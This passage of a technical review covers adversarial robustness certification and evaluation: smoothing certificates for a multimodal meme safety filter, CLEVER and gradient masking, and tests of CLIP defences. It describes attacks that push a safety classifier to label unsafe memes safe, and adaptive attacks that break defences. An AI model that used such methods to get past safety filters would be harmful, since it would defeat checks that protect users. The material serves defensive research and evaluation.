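The image radii look large partly because of the decision rule. The smoothed filter flags a meme if the probability p of an "unsafe" label exceeds a threshold τ of 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. For an image-only attack, the radius is σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), so this threshold adds 3.9σ compared with a majority vote. The average radius of 3.99 appears to be for σ = 1, since the text budget of 3.07 matches the result for that setting. If so, the low threshold accounts for nearly all of the radius. The certificates also cover only unsafe memes,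 and such a sensitive filter might flag many harmless ones.

Certificates were much weaker when the attacker could replace words anywhere in the prompt, with an average budget of 0.33 tokens for the joint method and 1.02 for text alone. Replacing one or two words is often enough to change the filter's decision. It may sometimes also make the meme harmless, in which case the label should change.

The researchers also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 examples, trying to increase the share of noisy copies that it labelled safe. To break a certificate, this share would have to exceed 99.995%. Within the certified budgets, it averaged 74%. Tripling the image budget raised it to only 77%, while allowing four more tokens raised it to 90%. (The paper also describes these figures as the share of trials that crossed the threshold, but that reading would contradict the certificates.) The gap between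 74% and 99.995% suggests that the certificates are conservative, though the attack ran for only 20 steps.

Certification would be too slow for many practical uses. Certifying one example with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end AI chip, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running the model took up nearly all of the time.

The interaction-only setting is also uncommon. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples, 7.5% were unsafe solely because of the combination of text and image. The average certified budgets for these examples were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

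### MMCert and missing evidence

MMCert, an earlier method from 2024, certifies multimodal models against a different attacker, who can add, delete or change a limited number of basic elements in each modality, such as words or image patches. The attacker can change each of these elements by any amount. MMCert runs the model on many random subsets of the elements, only some of which contain the few altered ones, and takes a vote.

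Certification by random subsampling works best when the evidence is redundant. If a meme is harmful only because of one particular word combined with one particular part of the picture, a random half of each modality contains both only a quarter of the time. If four separate elements are necessary, the chance falls to about 6%.

Delattre and colleagues tested this kind of subsampling on about 100 memes that LLaVA-Guard had correctly labelled unsafe. When they kept half of the elements, the average probability of an "unsafe" label fell from 100% to 12%, and they could certify none of the memes. Keeping all of one modality and a fifth of the other did not help.

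The drop shows that subsampling removes the evidence, but the count of zero certificates is not a fair comparison. The average of 12% is far above the joint method's threshold of 0.0046%, so at least some of the memes would have exceeded that threshold. The MMCert test apparently used a stricter one. The two methods also protect against different changes, because a small ℓ₂ change can alter every patch of an image at once.

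### Certificates for CLIP and for generated text

Smoothing can certify CLIP as an image classifier if the captions stay fixed. The vectors of the noisy images do not depend on the captions, so a program can store them and compare them with new captions without rerunning the image encoder. The new captions still need their own certificate because they move the boundary. Jain and colleagues mention smoothing for vision-language encoders in their survey, but describe certifying fusion and text generation end to end as a remaining challenge.

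For models that write text, Seferis and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and add noise only to the image. A judge sorts the replies into classes, and smoothing then works as it does for an ordinary classifier. The certificate guarantees the majority class among the replies to the noisy images. It does not guarantee the wording of any reply, or that the original model's reply, without the majority vote, would be in that class.

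The judge can make mistakes, so the share of replies that it labels harmless may differ from the share that really are. Let p be the true probability of a harmless reply, q the probability that the judge reports, and e the judge's error rate. If errors are equally likely in both directions, then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. At σ = 0.5, correcting for the judge's mistakes raises the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.80. Seferis and colleagues also prove that p is at least q whenever q is above one half and the error rate is below one half, so a user who does not know the error rate can use q directly.

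The correction is safe only if e is the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the judge actually makes no mistakes, p is 0.9 and the larger radius is unjustified. The proof also depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose the judge calls 20% of harmful replies harmless but never calls a harmless reply harmful. A reported 90% then corresponds to a true 87.5%, and the radius should be 0.58 instead of 0.64.

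The judge's error rates matter only for replies to noisy copies of the original image. Given a valid lower bound on p for those copies, the smoothing formula covers every altered image within the radius, including images an attacker designs to produce replies that fool the judge. Without a reliable error rate, the certificate still holds for the label the judge assigns, but not for whether the replies are harmless.

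## What local measurements can and cannot say about robustness

The fastest way to estimate an input's distance to the boundary is to divide its margin by the length of the margin's gradient. This first-order estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but it can be wrong by any factor for a network, because the margin and gradient are both measured only at the input.

### When the first-order estimate fails

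Dividing an image's margin by the rate at which it falls towards the decision boundary gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. This estimate can be too high or too low if the rate changes along the way. Suppose the margin is 1 and initially falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance, so the estimate is 1/0.1 = 10. If the rate increases by 1 per unit of distance, the margin after a distance t is 1 − 0.1t − t²/2, which reaches zero at t = 1.32. If the rate instead starts at 1 and decreases by 0.4 per unit of distance, the estimate is 1, but the boundary is 1.38 away.

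This can happen even when the boundary is flat. If the margin depends on a single pixel and follows the first formula, the boundary consists of two parallel planes, 1.32 from the image on one side and 1.52 on the other. The region between them is convex, and the boundary's curvature is zero everywhere. Only the score is curved, so measuring the boundary's curvature would not reveal the error.

### What each measurement establishes

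| Measurement at one input | Distance to the nearest boundary |
|---|---|
| Successful attack of size r | at most r |
| Certified radius r | at least r |
| Failed attack | no bound |
| Gradient, curvature or convexity score from sampled points | no bound |

A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the decision boundary, even after many restarts, and a sample of points can miss the place where the boundary comes closest. These measurements can still be useful evidence, such as for comparing models, but someone has to test how well they predict that distance.

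Across a test set, certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and successful attacks give an upper bound. Applying these bounds to new images adds sampling error, about 5 percentage points for an accuracy near 50% measured on 100 random images. The average can also hide a weak class. With ten equally common classes, a robust accuracy of 54% could be 60% in nine classes and zero in the tenth.

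Robust accuracy at one budget also doesn't determine robust accuracy at larger budgets. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) studies how fast the share of vulnerable inputs grows with the budget. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), two CIFAR-10 networks had similar accuracy under PGD at 8/255: 35.5% for one trained with a curvature penalty and 38% for one trained adversarially. At 16/255, the figures were 8% and 23%.

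With a second modality, only the upper bound still holds, because a certificate for the image alone does not cover joint attacks. Gradient-based estimates can also be wrong. Under the earlier rule that outputs "yes" if the larger of the audio and video numbers exceeds 1, the first-order estimate at (2, 1.5) is that lowering the audio number by 1 is enough to change the output, but lowering it alone never does, because the video number still exceeds 1.

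### The dispute over CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to improve on the single-point estimate by sampling gradients throughout a ball around the image. Their score, CLEVER, estimates the certified radius that a Lipschitz bound would give. For each rival class, it divides the margin by the steepest slope of the score difference in the ball.

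Finding that slope exactly is impractical, so CLEVER estimates it with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 and records the length of the longest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper end as its estimate of the steepest slope. The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images.

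If a successful attack is smaller than the score, the score is too high to be a lower bound. In tests with ℓ₂ attacks on ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but on 15–25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. On the other images, the attacks neither contradicted nor confirmed the score.

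This kind of sampling is risky in high dimensions. A random point in a ball of radius 5 around a 224 × 224 colour image is typically only about 0.013 from the image along any given direction. The chance that any of the 512,000 samples is more than 0.1 from the image along the attack direction is below one in 100 million. Successful ℓ₂ attacks on ResNet-50 with random target classes had an average length of 0.65, so CLEVER must extrapolate from gradients measured far from the attacker's path.

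Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where the extrapolation fails completely. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, this rounds each pixel value up to one of the levels of an 8-bit image, so the network remains about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

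CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the chance that a sample lands on a ramp can be made arbitrarily small by narrowing the ramps. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the ramps would have to be narrower than about 10⁻¹³ of a step for a 99% chance that none of the 512,000 samples lands on one. The true Lipschitz constant would then be enormous and the radius it certifies almost zero, while the CLEVER score would be at its maximum.

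Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers, which can turn a tiny gradient into zero without warning. His general objection was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know whether their network contains a staircase. Since the staircase's output is close to its input, CLEVER can use the real staircase in the forward pass and treat it as the identity when computing gradients. The paper also noted that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax.

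In a test on a DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, the average score for random target classes was 0.356 without any transformation, 0.262 with colour depth reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Both transformations mask gradients, but neither raised the score.

The reply also introduced a second-order version. Its formula has the same form as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' lower bound for a curved loss, but it uses the margin, the margin's gradient at the image and the margin's largest second derivative within the ball. It gives the correct value, 1.32, for the example at the start of this section. But the program again uses samples to estimate a maximum over the whole ball, this time of the second derivative.

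The reply shows how to handle a mask that the evaluator knows about and can replace. It does not help if training produced the mask, because there is no separate layer to replace. Goodfellow's general objection also still holds, and the Inception-v3 results, which involve no masking layer, support it.

### Checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are a poor guide to finding them. The gradients may be close to zero, point the wrong way or change randomly from one run to the next. Goodfellow's staircase shows that this can happen while the decision boundary hardly moves.

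Gomes lists three warning signs from earlier work: an attack without gradients does better than one with them, a larger budget does not lower accuracy, or an attack with no budget limit fails on some images. An unlimited attack should always succeed, since it could turn every image grey. Gomes adds a fourth sign, a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones, such as multi-step attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except in the last column. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs at nearby random points, and AutoAttack is a standard set of complementary attacks.

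| Network | Clean | One step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 8.0% |
| Trained against one-step attacks (failed run) | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 70.0% |
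| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 61.5% |

With AutoAttack as the stronger attack, all four masked networks show the fourth sign, with gaps of 32.5 to 73 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the network trained against PGD. With PGD as the stronger attack, the gap is at most 4 points for two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, so the result of this check depends on which stronger attack is used. The failed one-step run shows none of the other three signs. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy only slightly for both published defences. The unlimited attack failed on 4% of images for Adversarial Interpolation but succeeded on every image for Feature Scatter.

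The network with gradient clipping shows that the gradient-free check can miss masking. PGD did far better than SPSA against this network, yet PGD still left 11.5% accuracy where AutoAttack left none. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) relies on this check for models that classify inputs by their similarity to training examples. SPSA exposed masking in one type of model but was weaker than PGD on the others. The paper takes this as confirmation that the others had no masking, but Gomes's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

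### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how inaccurate a standard evaluation can be. It gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and attaches a separate classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the classifiers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class.

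In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) traced the masking to the random noise and CrossMax. The noise changes the gradient on every run. CrossMax probably hides useful directions because a class's final score depends on only a few layers' scores at a time, so a small change to the others has no visible effect.

They therefore attacked a version of the defence that averages the layers' scores, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table starts with PGD, and each row adds to the attack in the row before. The budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

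| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Adding a second adapted attack lowered the figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images per dataset, so the sampling error is about 3 points, far too small to explain the drop.

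Two existing checks would have revealed the problem. The first plots the loss over a plane through the image. The plot had many sharp spikes, and most of them disappeared when the researchers fixed the random choices. The second tests the attack itself by retraining the last layer so that every test input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack. The attack passed only 60% of these tests.

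The defence's low accuracy under the adapted attack shows that a network can have easily interpreted gradients without being robust. When an attack on the defended network started from a blank image and aimed at "cat", it produced cat-like features, as such attacks often do on robust networks. The defence had seemed credible partly for this reason.

The first version of the attackers' evaluation also had a bug, which Fort found. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times too large. A successful attack bounds the distance to the decision boundary only if the size of its change is measured correctly, so Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

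### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Adversarial training takes less compute with one-step attacks, but a one-step attack works well only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. Training can make the attack fail by bending the loss instead of moving the boundary away. In Gomes's plots of masked networks, the loss along the gradient rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell, so a full step overshot the peak. When masking appears suddenly during training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.

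*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded such a collapse in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. In one epoch (a single pass through the training data), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
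|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between one-step and PGD attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A weak multi-step attack did not detect the collapse. Robust accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

Two local measurements helped to predict which networks and images would fail, though neither gives the distance to the boundary. Over the 200–300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Images with small margins also tended to become vulnerable first, and the order was partly the same in a second training run (a rank correlation of 0.48).

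Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. On the straight path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to reverse the drift. The averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse, but in 4 of 11 benchmark runs they also collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later.

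Pan's remedy resets the network to its averaged weights whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on held-out images. The reset prevented lasting collapse in every run when combined with loss terms that keep the scores for clean and attacked images close together, but it failed with plain one-step training. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including random starting points for the attack and training that encourages the loss to stay locally linear.

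### Scores that need no attack

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether gradients can reveal a model's robustness by recording the path of PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies showed similar rises in loss and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the answer changed separated the networks better, but that number is itself the result of an attack.

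*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a different measure, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA). SGA computes one gradient per image and measures how well the edges in a map of the gradient's signs overlap with the edges in the image. It is based on the idea that robust models respond more to the shapes in an image than to scattered pixels.

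They compared the resulting rankings of 38 models with rankings by accuracy under 50-step PGD. Each score used ten unlabelled photographs. The table gives the share of model pairs that each method put in the same order as accuracy under the attack did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Classifiers, including CLIP-type models | Models that write answers |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87% | 73% |
| CLEVER | 81% | 43% |
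| First-order distance estimate | 79% | 59% |

The first-order estimate and CLEVER rank classifiers fairly well, even though neither gives a reliable distance. Both did poorly on vision-language models that write answers, which have no fixed list of classes for computing a margin. Only five such models were tested, which gives ten pairs, so SGA's 73% is also weak evidence.

The reference ranking comes from PGD with a single start, which may overrate models with masked gradients. PGD ranked one robust version of CLIP first of seven, while SGA usually ranked it fifth, and the study does not establish which is right. Choosing the best of SGA's 4,608 possible settings after seeing the reference ranking would raise overall agreement from 84% to 98%, so the choice of settings matters. Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first screening step and say that its scores are not security guarantees.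 The interpretable gradients of "Ensemble everything everywhere" are a reason to take that warning seriously.

### Whether a route exists and whether an attack finds it

Robust accuracy combines whether a short route across the boundary exists with whether a given method can follow it. Huang's theory, published in October 2026, separates the two. The minimum budget needed to cross the boundary shows whether a short route exists. To assess whether a method can follow it, Huang measures how much each unit of the attacker's movement reduces the budget still needed. This rate is the steepness of the remaining budget multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction of fastest progress.

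Under ordinary ℓ₂ distance, moving straight towards the nearest boundary reduces the distance to it by one unit per unit travelled. An attacker who always moves within 60 degrees of that direction reduces the distance by at least half a unit per unit travelled, and so reaches the boundary after travelling at most twice the minimum distance. At 90 degrees, this guarantee disappears. In these terms, gradient masking means that the gradient is at a large angle to the direction of the nearest boundary.

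The separation depends on which paths the theory includes, because Huang defines the minimum budget over the paths available to a chosen attack mechanism. If that set contains only the paths of a weak attack, masking raises the minimum, and the model appears to have no short path. The set must therefore include every path within the budget. The theory also needs many regularity assumptions and provides no algorithm. Computing the rate requires knowing the distance to the boundary, which evaluators don't know.

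### How researchers test defences for vision-language models

Many recent defences for CLIP work at test time, correcting the image or its vector without retraining the model. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard evaluation, in which researchers attack the original CLIP model and then give the altered images to the defended one. This measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. It gives little information about the distance to the defended model's boundary, because the attack did not search for that boundary.

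Even within this setting, results depend on the strength of the attack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that the earlier test-time counterattack defence offers limited robustness against 100-step PGD. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences weaken sharply as attacks get stronger, because they usually apply a fixed amount of correction suited to a narrow range of attack budgets. Its own method sets the amount of correction by comparing how far an image's vector moves under strong noise and under weak noise. This comparison is also a local measurement, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to produce images for which it looks normal.

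Some researchers do test against attackers who know the defence. *ATAC* (2025) corrects CLIP's image vectors directly, and reports that this defence kept some robustness under attacks adapted to it and did better than other test-time defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, found no single procedure that detects gradient masking in all of deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case suggests testing a test-time defence by attacking the whole pipeline, averaging gradients over its random steps and replacing any step that blocks gradients.
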